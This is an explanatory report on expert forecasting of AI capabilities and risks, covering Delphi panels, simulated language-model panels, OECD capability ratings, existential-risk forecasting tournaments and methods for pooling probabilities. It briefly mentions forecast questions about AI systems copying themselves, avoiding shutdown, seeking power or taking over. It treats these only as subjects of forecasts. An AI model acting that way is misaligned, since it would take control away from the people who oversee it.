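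Each task took 15 minutes. The experts spent seven and a half minutes reading and making a first estimate, with a short reason for it, five minutes looking at the others' estimates and discussing them, and two and a half minutes revising. They worked in two separate groups, with people from the same organisation split between them. Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question.

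The experts knew from the start that professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts' estimates rose to between 30% and 35% for the AI systems of the time, and to between 40% and 65% for a system that could solve the benchmark's hardest tasks. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the two groups' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points per task, although both groups had the same material and followed the same steps. That difference is larger than the 5 to 10 points that the experts attributed to existing AI. With so few people in each group, it could come from who was in the groups or from what they said to each other.

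One of the main purposes of the discussion stage is to catch misunderstandings of the question, and the pilot also shows that five minutes can be too short for this. Murray and colleagues had to exclude two experts' answers because conversations after the workshop confirmed that both experts had misinterpreted the question.

Giving everyone the 25% figure at the start departs from the guide by Hemming and colleagues, who advise withholding background information until the discussion so that experts don't anchor on it. There was a good reason to show it earlier here, because the study was meant to measure how much AI changes the chance of success, and answers from experts with different starting points would have been hard to compare.

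### Fifty estimates from each expert

The second study gave the experts far more time and work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) broke one type of attack into ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the chance of success at each step. The experts estimated each factor at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of the four IDEA numbers and a written reason, so one round required 200 numbers and two required 400.

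The experts completed the first round in their own time. Superforecasters then facilitated an online meeting where the experts discussed each other's estimates and reasons. Afterwards, the experts made their second estimates alone. In the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say the commitment is up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. The IDEA guide allows two to six weeks for at most 20 to 30 questions.

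The workload had visible effects. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part. To save effort, the team didn't ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. Lorenz and Fritz, who later analysed the experts' worksheets, found that 13% of the spaces for reasons were blank. The team built nine risk models but could run a human panel for only one.

The meeting did bring out things that the experts' numbers, or an average of them, would not have shown. On the step in which attackers extract money, many experts felt they couldn't generalise from the benchmark, since an AI system that is good at coding puzzles may be no better at negotiating. The wide spread in their estimates for that step partly reflected this doubt about the benchmark.

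Lorenz and Fritz report that their measure of spread within the panel fell by about a quarter between rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55. Yet only 0.6% of the experts' written reasons mentioned the panel's average or the feedback. The experts rarely recorded why they moved closer together, so a reader can't tell whether they were responding to an argument or a number. Comparing published figures from different rounds can also mislead. At the highest level of AI ability, the mean first-round answer for the number of attackers was 52, and the median second-round answer was 30. Some of that difference would probably exist even if nobody had changed their mind, because one figure is a mean and the other a median.

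The true values are unknown, so nobody can tell whether the second estimates were better. Murray and colleagues instead checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as they arguably should if everyone has the same information. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.80 for another. A low correlation may indicate overconfidence, though an expert who knows something the others don't can reasonably be far from the average and still confident. Other odd answers are easier to act on, because an organiser who reads the first round closely can ask about them before the second. For example, one expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of AI ability.

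The team also had to turn each set of four numbers into a full probability curve. For quantities, it used a PERT distribution, which has a lower limit a, a peak m and an upper limit b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, so limits of 5 and 65 hours and a peak at 20 give a mean of 25. This calculation treats the best guess as the most likely value, though the IDEA format does not specify this. Hemming and colleagues note that there is not yet a standard way to fit curves to IDEA answers, so a team that fits them should tell its experts beforehand how it will interpret their numbers.

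Outside experts checked the baselines before the panel saw them. In a small test of this check, the team sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. The result is reassuring about that reviewer, but the team tested only one, and smaller errors would be harder to spot than deliberate ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) still lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the field's challenges.

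### Language models as panelists

A human Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, which helps explain the interest in simulated panels. Lorenz and Fritz propose running Delphi with a language model in every role. They give the model five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and have each produce an estimate with reasons. The model then acts as mediator and summarises the answers without names, and each persona revises its estimate. Repeating the pilot's five questions with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

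Their main test of accuracy used benchmark scores that were already known. They hid one AI agent's score, showed the personas the other agents' scores with descriptions, and asked them for the missing score.

| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1) | Average error in percentage points (same order) | Error from guessing the average of the other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
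| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

Memory doesn't seem to explain these results. Without the other agents' scores, the models recalled Cybench results with errors of 18.9 and 13.4 points, and they did nearly as well on results published after their training data ended. But the test is easier than most forecasting, because someone who knows that a system is better than one and worse than another can place its score between theirs. Part of the correlation on BountyBench comes from some types of task being much easier than others, and within a single type it averages 0.71. The personas' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

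The correlations also can't show that Delphi works with language models, because this test had only one round, so the personas never saw a summary or revised their estimates. The figures are evidence that a model can estimate a score from similar scores.

Lorenz and Fritz ran two rounds when they used language models to repeat three studies of human experts. On the pilot's questions, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human group by an average of 5.0 points, much less than the human groups differed from each other. In the larger cyber study, the models came close to the experts on probabilities but not always on counts. At the highest level of AI ability, the median estimate of the number of attackers was 30 for the humans, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Claude Opus 4.1. In the third study, on sea-level rise, both models' medians for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human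 median. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini matched the direction of earlier expert conclusions on 84% of 32 items, though direction is easier to get right than a number. Agreement with experts is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the experts are right.

### Whether personas are independent

One question in the larger cyber study shows how a second round can affect a simulated panel. The worksheet listed an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who paid, and a 30% chance that a victim would pay. The human experts based their answers on $550,000, as intended. In each model's panel, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000.

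The mediator's summary in the Claude Opus 4.1 panel then gave an average of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher. That expert, the only persona that had read the question as intended, cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier. Its counterpart in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and pointed out that the others might be mixing two quantities. Human Delphi panels can fail in the same way if a summary reports that someone is an outlier but not why. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona's first estimate for the lowest level of AI ability was within 6% of $550,000.

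One would expect four personas to make the same mistake if they shared a source of error. In that study, the choice of model affected the estimates more than the description of the expert did. In the first round, personas of the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, these gaps fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. Replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas changed the pilot estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

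*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found the same pattern in a different task, in which models labelled 825 utterances. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.68 to 0.90 between personas of one model and 0.48 to 0.64 between different models given the same persona. The researchers also had models simulate a discussion that two experts had already held. Even when given the experts' original labels, the models reached the label the experts had agreed on only about half the time.

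Personas of one model therefore shouldn't count as independent experts. None of these studies measures the correlation between the personas' errors. If it were 0.9, then by the formula for the effective number of experts, five personas would be worth 1.09 independent experts, and no number of personas would be worth more than 1.11. Using different models helps, though perhaps not by much. At a correlation of 0.6, which is within the range that *RoPoLL* measured between models, five models would be worth about 1.5 independent experts.

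A second round seems to add little except agreement. When Murray and colleagues built their own panel from five personas of Claude Sonnet 4.5, another round didn't noticeably improve the estimates, so they used only one round. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and the disagreement between different models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. A report that includes a simulated panel should give the panel's result separately, name the model, and not count the personas as experts.

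Simulated panels may be more useful for testing questions than for answering them. Repeating the larger cyber study with GPT-5.1 cost about $11, and the models' reasoning showed that the ransom question could be read in two ways. An organiser could run such a check and fix the wording before asking nine experts for a month of their time.

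## What happened when AI experts deliberated

Three projects have asked AI experts to discuss their judgements and reported how much their answers changed. The OECD asked computer scientists what AI could already do, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran two projects on whether AI might cause a global catastrophe by 2100. In all three, participants talked at length and their recorded answers changed little, though the reasons probably differed between the projects.

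### Rating AI on tests written for people

For its pilot study in 2016, the OECD brought computer scientists together for two days to rate whether current AI could answer each of the 113 questions in its Survey of Adult Skills (yes, no or maybe). The survey tests abilities such as literacy and numeracy. The experts agreed that "current" AI meant what a development team could achieve with one year and $1 million. They also forecast how AI would do in later years, and were more confident about the next five years than the next 10 to 20 because they could link the nearer forecasts to research already under way.

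The long meeting helped the group work out what it was rating. But as Baret and colleagues explain, it was expensive, limited how many experts could take part and left them little time to think alone. When the project repeated the exercise in 2021, it used a modified Delphi method. Experts rated the questions separately in an online survey, saw a summary of the group's ratings and discussed it in a three-hour online meeting. They could then change their ratings, but nobody did, and the project dropped the option from later studies.

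The meeting may still have changed the experts' minds. They often said they would now rate a question differently, but few people want to do a long survey twice, so the recorded ratings are first-round estimates. The effect of the discussion appears only in notes of what people said. Someone comparing the ratings before and after would see no change and could wrongly conclude that the discussion had no effect. An organiser could avoid this by collecting a second private rating, before the meeting ends, on the few questions where ratings differed most.

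In 2021 the experts' numeracy ratings were split, but their written reasons and the discussion showed that they broadly agreed about what AI could do with those questions. The ratings differed because some experts had rated whether a team could build a system to answer this particular set, while others had treated the questions as samples of a broad ability. Two experts might both believe that a system tuned to the test would pass it but fail on slightly different problems, yet one would answer yes under the first interpretation and the other no under the second.

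Some forecasts did differ because the experts knew different things. A language specialist who hadn't followed computer vision might underrate AI on questions with pictures, and could learn about newer results from a colleague at the meeting.

The project tried to fix the wording by giving experts a longer description of each test, with sample questions, and telling them to imagine one system that takes the whole test. The experts understood the task better, but their ratings still varied considerably. Between 2016 and the later studies, agreement rose on literacy but not on numeracy. The response scale may have added to the problem. The project's advisers favoured asking experts how confident they were that AI could do a task, which combines AI's ability and the expert's certainty in one number. A middling answer could then come from an expert who knows the systems well and thinks they would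 pass about half the time, or from one who hardly knows them but doesn't choose "don't know".

These studies relied on a core group of 10 to 15 people. To see whether a larger group would answer differently, the project surveyed new experts without holding a meeting. The survey asked about science questions from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds. Only 33 people finished it, and 15 of them were graduate students. The project had randomly assigned different rewards to 44 senior scientists who had expressed interest. More than half of those offered only money completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship of a report.

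Baret and colleagues conclude that a small group gives much the same overall result as a larger one. Correlated errors may explain this. If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, then by the formula for the effective number of experts, ten experts are worth 2.7 independent ones and 33 are worth 3.1. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the small group had also met and had worked with the project for longer.

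### From ratings to capability indicators

The OECD wanted to update its measurements every two to five years, but even the small group had taken more time and money than expected. The experts also never agreed closely enough to give one clear figure per question. Since they kept justifying their ratings with benchmark results, the project began collecting those results itself.

The OECD continued to use experts for the indicators it published in 2025, which are described in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. The indicators are nine scales for abilities such as language, social interaction and creativity. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped to develop them, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Each scale has five levels, described in words, from problems that AI has already solved to everything that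 humans can do in that area. Experts judge whether a benchmark is relevant to the ability and how far to trust the result, and they estimate AI's level where no good test exists.

This arrangement suits what the earlier panels did well, which was to agree on a description of AI even when their ratings differed. But good tests are scarcest for social interaction, creativity and the upper levels of the scales, so the assessment relies most on expert judgement where there are the fewest test results to check it against. The OECD also planned to return to surveys for abilities that public benchmarks miss. A new expert panel would be surveyed monthly, starting in 2026, in a format modelled on the University of Chicago's survey of economists.

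### Four months of debate about AI risk

Persuading others was part of the task in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, whereas the OECD's experts had no particular reason to win each other over. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate and long-run risks in general. The 169 participants went through four stages, starting with private forecasts and then debating in teams. Experts and superforecasters met only in the later stages. The institute offered prizes for well-argued written reasons.

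Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the superforecasters nor the experts materially changed the other group's views. A post by Hadshar and the institute gives the median AI forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts at the end of the tournament.

| Final median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
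| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For outcomes by 2100, the experts' figures are roughly six and eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio for extinction by 2030 is 200, but it deserves less attention because people's answers about such tiny chances can depend heavily on whether they give a percentage or odds.

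The two groups were closer on what AI would be able to do. Experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, while superforecasters expected it in 2035. The two groups often agreed about other short-term developments.

A survey after the tournament gives a rough test of whether capability forecasts were behind the dispute. Respondents estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence, defined mainly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% without the assumption, and the experts' was 6%, up from 2%. The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Fixing the date should have brought the two groups close together if they had disagreed mainly about when such AI would arrive. The survey used slightly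 different wording for extinction, so the comparison is loose, but most of the dispute seems to have been about what happens after the technology arrives.

### Eight weeks of argument in pairs

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other's arguments, or that the superforecasters had not understood the case for worry. The institute had already run a follow-up in April and May 2023 that could test these suspicions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

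The institute chose 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to give AI more than a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years that left fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

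The median sceptic put in 80 hours over the eight weeks, and the median concerned participant put in 31. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
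|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' median rose and their mean fell, so the group had no clear direction of movement. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs. Three said this was because policymakers and the public had taken AI risk more seriously than expected in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Another had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason.

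We therefore shouldn't assume that persuasion caused the whole fall from 25% to 20%. A comparison group that followed the same news without debating it would have shown how much of the change came from the debate.

### What the best test question could settle

The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their views about 2100. Together with the organisers they came up with about 250 ideas. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of the four most promising. For each crux, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then used each person's estimates to calculate how likely that person should think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

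One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. In the Forecasting Research Institute's analysis, the median pair of opponents, one from each side, had forecasts 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer should narrow that gap to 21.48 points on average, a reduction of about 5%.

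That sounds like a verdict on how entrenched the two sides were, but the arithmetic would keep the figure small for many reasonable people too. A coherent forecaster can't expect her own forecast to rise or fall on average, since if she did, she should change it now. Take an invented pair with these forecasts:

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the dangerous finding | 60% | 20% | |
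| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% | 24 |
| If the finding occurs | 30% | 3% | 27 |
| If it does not | 17.5% | 0.5% | 17 |

The expected gap is 0.6 × 27 + 0.4 × 17 = 23 points using the concerned forecaster's probabilities, and 0.2 × 27 + 0.8 × 17 = 19 points using the sceptic's. Each expects the gap to narrow because they expect the other to move. This expected narrowing comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely the finding is. If they agreed on that, neither could expect the gap to narrow, as long as the concerned forecaster's number stayed higher with or without the finding.

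The institute adds that if one question could be expected to remove much of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The sceptics' low forecasts also limit how far they can expect to move. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance that it will rise to 1% or higher. The actual answer in 2030 may still matter more than its expected effect suggests. In the invented pair, the gap would shrink by seven points if the finding didn't appear.

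The two groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Progress on many AI capabilities and AI's near-term effect on the economy were weak cruxes. So a panel that forecasts benchmark scores well may do little to settle an argument about risk, even though people on both sides often cite such scores.

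### Why the numbers stayed apart

A failure to listen doesn't explain the outcome of the 2023 project well. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants at the end for the best arguments on each side, most summaries of the other side's case matched what that side said for itself. The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case did omit at least one argument, that human survival would need many things to go right. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, although a few people complained of being misunderstood.

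People can understand an argument and still look mainly for reasons to dismiss it. Karger and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind for the tournament, suggesting that participants searched for evidence that confirmed their views. They think participants did this more freely on distant questions because the outcome was less likely to embarrass them. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This pattern is ambiguous, because anyone who expects danger only from much more powerful future systems would forecast the same way. But these participants also overestimated others' long-run forecasts, which is harder to excuse because the tournament was built around learning what others think.

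Weak incentives may have contributed to the gap between experts and superforecasters. The institute couldn't pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. A superforecaster could earn a good score by predicting that the experts' median would be 3%, without changing her own forecast. About half the experts dropped out (51%, against 19% of superforecasters), and some participants later recalled that their energy had faded by the time the two sides met. In 2023 the institute paid people by the hour and got far more work on the single topic of AI, but the gap remained, so more effort alone evidently wasn't enough to close it. Neither project could test what a real reward for accuracy about 2100 would have done.

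Differences in worldview explain more. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. This group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

With starting points that far apart, two people can interpret all the evidence identically and still disagree. Suppose one begins at 0.1% and the other at 25%, and both think a new finding is twice as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, they move to 0.2% and 40%, so the gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to about 40. To reach 25%, the sceptic would need evidence that is 333 times as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it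 isn't. Eight weeks of forum posts and video calls are unlikely to provide evidence that strong.

This doesn't fully explain why neither side treated the other's forecasts as evidence. Anyone who thought her opponents were as well informed and careful as she was should have moved her forecast some way towards theirs for that reason alone. By not doing so, participants showed that they trusted their own side's judgement more. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because if trusted peers changed their minds, that would signal new information, though they can't rule out conformity. The two groups certainly had different social circles. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common,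 compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The institute also picked the 2023 participants because they disagreed, and the sceptics had already been through the tournament without changing their minds. On the forum where the institute posted its summary, one commenter said that an argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade careful forecasters after so many hours. A participant objected that the forecasters' resistance would be much stronger evidence if the institute had not selected them for their scepticism. The objection is a good one, and it also means that an ordinary panel might converge more than this one did.

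Beliefs can also change little in fields other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had worked with intellectual opponents in this way. By their own accounts, about 34% saw some change of belief on either side, 24% saw none and 41% said it was complicated.

Unclear questions are the best explanation for the OECD's split ratings, but they don't explain the gap over AI risk well. The institute checked by asking about a simpler event, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median forecasts were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. A commenter on the forum thought that the institute's definition of existential catastrophe left out most of the AI takeovers he worried about, because people would survive them. The omission is real, but including those takeovers would probably raise the concerned group's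 forecast as well.

Changing the time limit made far more difference. The researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being. The median forecasts were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Both groups also thought AI had about a 90% chance of outperforming humans in more than 95% of economically important cognitive fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would gain that influence once it had the ability. A panel that asked only about the risk by 2100 would have found one group's forecast to be more than 160 times the other's and missed how much they agreed on.

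### Convergence and accuracy

These discussions show how much participants' views converged, but not whether they became more accurate. The OECD's experts rated systems they had imagined, so there were no results to check their ratings against.

Neither side in the debate over AI risk had a forecasting record that gave the other good reason to defer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those near-term results don't show which side's long-run view is better.

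If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, that will be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Someone who put the risk at 0.12% will have given that outcome a 99.88% chance, and someone who said 20% will have given it 80%, so the outcome favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.25. Forecasts on many smaller questions can provide more evidence than a forecast on a single large one, and the tournament has a batch of smaller questions that resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says these will help to show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead view existential risk differently from everyone else.

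## Combining the answers into one forecast

The two sides in the debate over AI risk argued for months and still disagreed widely. Most panels finish with several different answers, and an organiser who wants one forecast needs a formula to combine them. Formulas can give quite different results, so it is best to choose one before seeing the answers.

### Three averages of the same five answers

Suppose five experts put the chance that an AI system will pass a certain test by 2030 at 2%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. The mean of these answers is 34.4%, and the median is 20%.

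The third common method is the geometric mean of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% is 0.25 and 90% is 9. The organiser multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and turns the result back into a probability:

(0.0204 × 0.111 × 0.25 × 1 × 9)^(1/5) = 0.348

0.348 / (1 + 0.348) = 25.8%

Averaging the logarithms of the odds (log-odds) gives the same answer as taking the geometric mean of the odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this method logarithmic pooling and averaging the probabilities linear pooling.

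| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 90% | 34.4% | 20% | 25.8% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 90% | 34.0% | 20% | 16.0% |
| 2%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 99.9% | 36.4% | 20% | 47.2% |

Lowering the first answer from 2% to 0.1% reduces the mean of the five answers by only 0.38 percentage points. But the odds go from 49 to 1 against to 999 to 1 against, so the geometric mean of odds falls by more than a third. Raising the 90% answer to 99.9% increases the geometric mean of odds sharply. Neither change affects the median.

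### What to make of an extreme answer

The mean is the right formula when the experts describe different cases, only one of which will apply. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the example of an ambiguous question with a 30% chance of a yes under one reading and an 80% chance under the other. If the readings are equally likely, the overall chance of a yes is the mean, 55%. Two AI experts might differ in the same way because one assumes that a huge data centre will open on time and the other assumes that it won't. If the organiser thinks a delay is more likely, she can give the second expert's forecast more weight.

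The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends averaging the probabilities when one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and you don't know whom to trust. This gives 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If each expert is equally likely to be the one worth believing, 5.5% is correct.

The geometric mean of odds treats a very low or very high answer as a sign of strong evidence. That makes sense if an expert who says 0.1% has seen the test and knows it needs something no AI system can do, but less sense if she only means "very unlikely" and would have said 1% on another day. The method is also risky for tiny probabilities because the response format can shift them a great deal, as with the question about human extinction.

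The median limits the influence of extreme answers, whether they are careless or well informed. It can also be unstable when a panel splits into camps. If three experts say 5% and two say 60%, the median is 5%. If one of the three switches to 60%, the median jumps to 60%, while the mean only rises from 27% to 38%.

Answers of 0% or 100% break the geometric mean of odds. A single 0% makes the combined forecast 0%, whatever the other experts answer. If another expert says 100%, the formula divides zero by zero. Some software returns 50% in that case, but Tammet and colleagues point out that this is a convention and doesn't follow from the formula.

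The best remedy is to ask the expert what she meant by 0%. If the survey accepted only whole percentages, she may have meant anything below half a percent. An organiser who can't ask can replace the zero with a small number, but the choice of number affects the result. If the 2% in the example had been 0%, the combined forecast would be 23.2% with a substitute of 1%, 16.0% with 0.1%, and 4.6% with one in a million. The median is safer when the result depends this much on an arbitrary substitute.

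### When the experts know different things

Suppose two experts start at 50%, each sees separate evidence, and each reaches 80%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 80%, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence should be more confident than that. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

Tammet and colleagues simulated pairs of forecasts to see how much worse the result is when they are combined with a badly chosen formula. They imagined a gambler who bets at even odds and splits her money between yes and no according to the combined probability. Their results imply that a gambler using a badly chosen formula would typically have, after ten bets, the following share of the money she could have had with the right one.

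| Where the two forecasts come from | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible cases, of which one applies | 100% | 99% | 55% |
| Independent evidence | 54% | 62% | 100% |
| Independent evidence, with both sources stating log-odds twice as large as they should | 90% | 100% | 44% |

The mean and the geometric mean of odds perform similarly in all three rows. The choice between them matters much less than whether the experts have independent evidence and whether they overstate it. The simulations used only two sources and known rules for generating their forecasts, but an organiser has to guess which row describes her panel.

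### Pushing the result away from 50%

Multiplying odds is a strong form of extremising, which means pushing a combined probability away from 50%. The usual formula raises the odds to a power a:

new probability = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

If a is 1, the forecast doesn't change. Larger values move the forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The 25.8% in the example becomes 17.0% with a = 1.5 and 6.7% with a = 2.5.

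Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why moving a combined forecast away from 50% can help. The first reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best possible forecast is 99%, an expert can err upwards by at most one point but downwards by many, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median is much less affected. The second reason, which applies to the median too, is that an expert who knows she lacks relevant information sensibly moves her answer towards 50%. If the others have the missing information, the panel as a whole has less reason for caution than any one member.

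The second reason does not apply if the experts have copied one another or read the same report. In the earlier example of five experts at 70%, a is 5 if each expert has a separate fact and 1 if they all rely on the same report. Between these extremes, the right value of a for the geometric mean of odds is the effective number of experts, provided that they are well calibrated, start from even odds and have bell-shaped errors in log-odds with equal correlations. For 20 experts with a correlation of 0.3, a is about 3.0. If they all state log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies, the organiser should halve a to 1.5.

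Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) reach a similar conclusion in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, using a model in which experts have both private and shared information. Private information generally favours extremising, because every forecast includes the same starting probability and averaging gives it too much weight. Shared information weakens the case for extremising and can even justify moving the average back towards the starting probability.

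That starting probability need not be 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so the combined forecast should be higher than 30%, but the standard formula would lower it because 30% is below 50%. If two forecasters with independent evidence both say 30%, the correct combination is 42%, while multiplying their odds without allowing for the base rate gives 16%. An organiser forecasting a new AI milestone rarely has a base rate as reliable as a rainfall record, so she may not know whether to raise or lower the average.

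No formula for combining forecasts can recover information that is useful only when the experts' knowledge is put together. Suppose a training run will succeed only if a new method works on a laboratory's new chips. One expert knows the method and another knows the chips, but each alone can only forecast 50%. Any average of their forecasts is also 50%, though a short conversation could settle the question. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves that difficult cases remain even under a condition meant to limit this kind of dependence between experts' information. In the worst case with k experts, no formula achieves more than 1/k of the improvement that pooling their information would bring, which is no better than picking an expert at random.

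### The tournament evidence for extremising

Baron and colleagues tested extremising on 80 two-option questions from the first year of the geopolitical forecasting tournament that the Good Judgment Project entered. For each question, they split the forecasters into two halves by self-rated expertise. They then found the value of a that minimised the Brier score, a measure of squared error.

| Forecasters and method | Best a | Score before | Score after |
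|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Consistent with the theory, medians needed less extremising than means, and forecasts from people who thought they knew more needed less than forecasts from people who thought they knew less. Before extremising, the median was more accurate than the mean in both groups, but afterwards the mean was more accurate.

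The size of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers chose each value of a using the same questions they scored it on. The values barely changed when the researchers left out one question at a time, so no single question produced the result. But this doesn't show how well the same values would have worked on the next year's questions. Baron and colleagues also report later cases in which the best a was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were too extreme.

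Other evidence favours some extremising. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, built a one-parameter formula that works with log-odds and applied it to forecasts from more than 1,300 people. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the tournament team began with simple means and medians, then gave recent forecasts more weight and made its combined forecasts more extreme, and these algorithms gave it a critical advantage. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) models experts who have different amounts of information, and shows that slightly extremising an average similar to the mean of log-odds is then more likely to help than to hurt. This supports a cautious value of *a* more than a value of 2.5.

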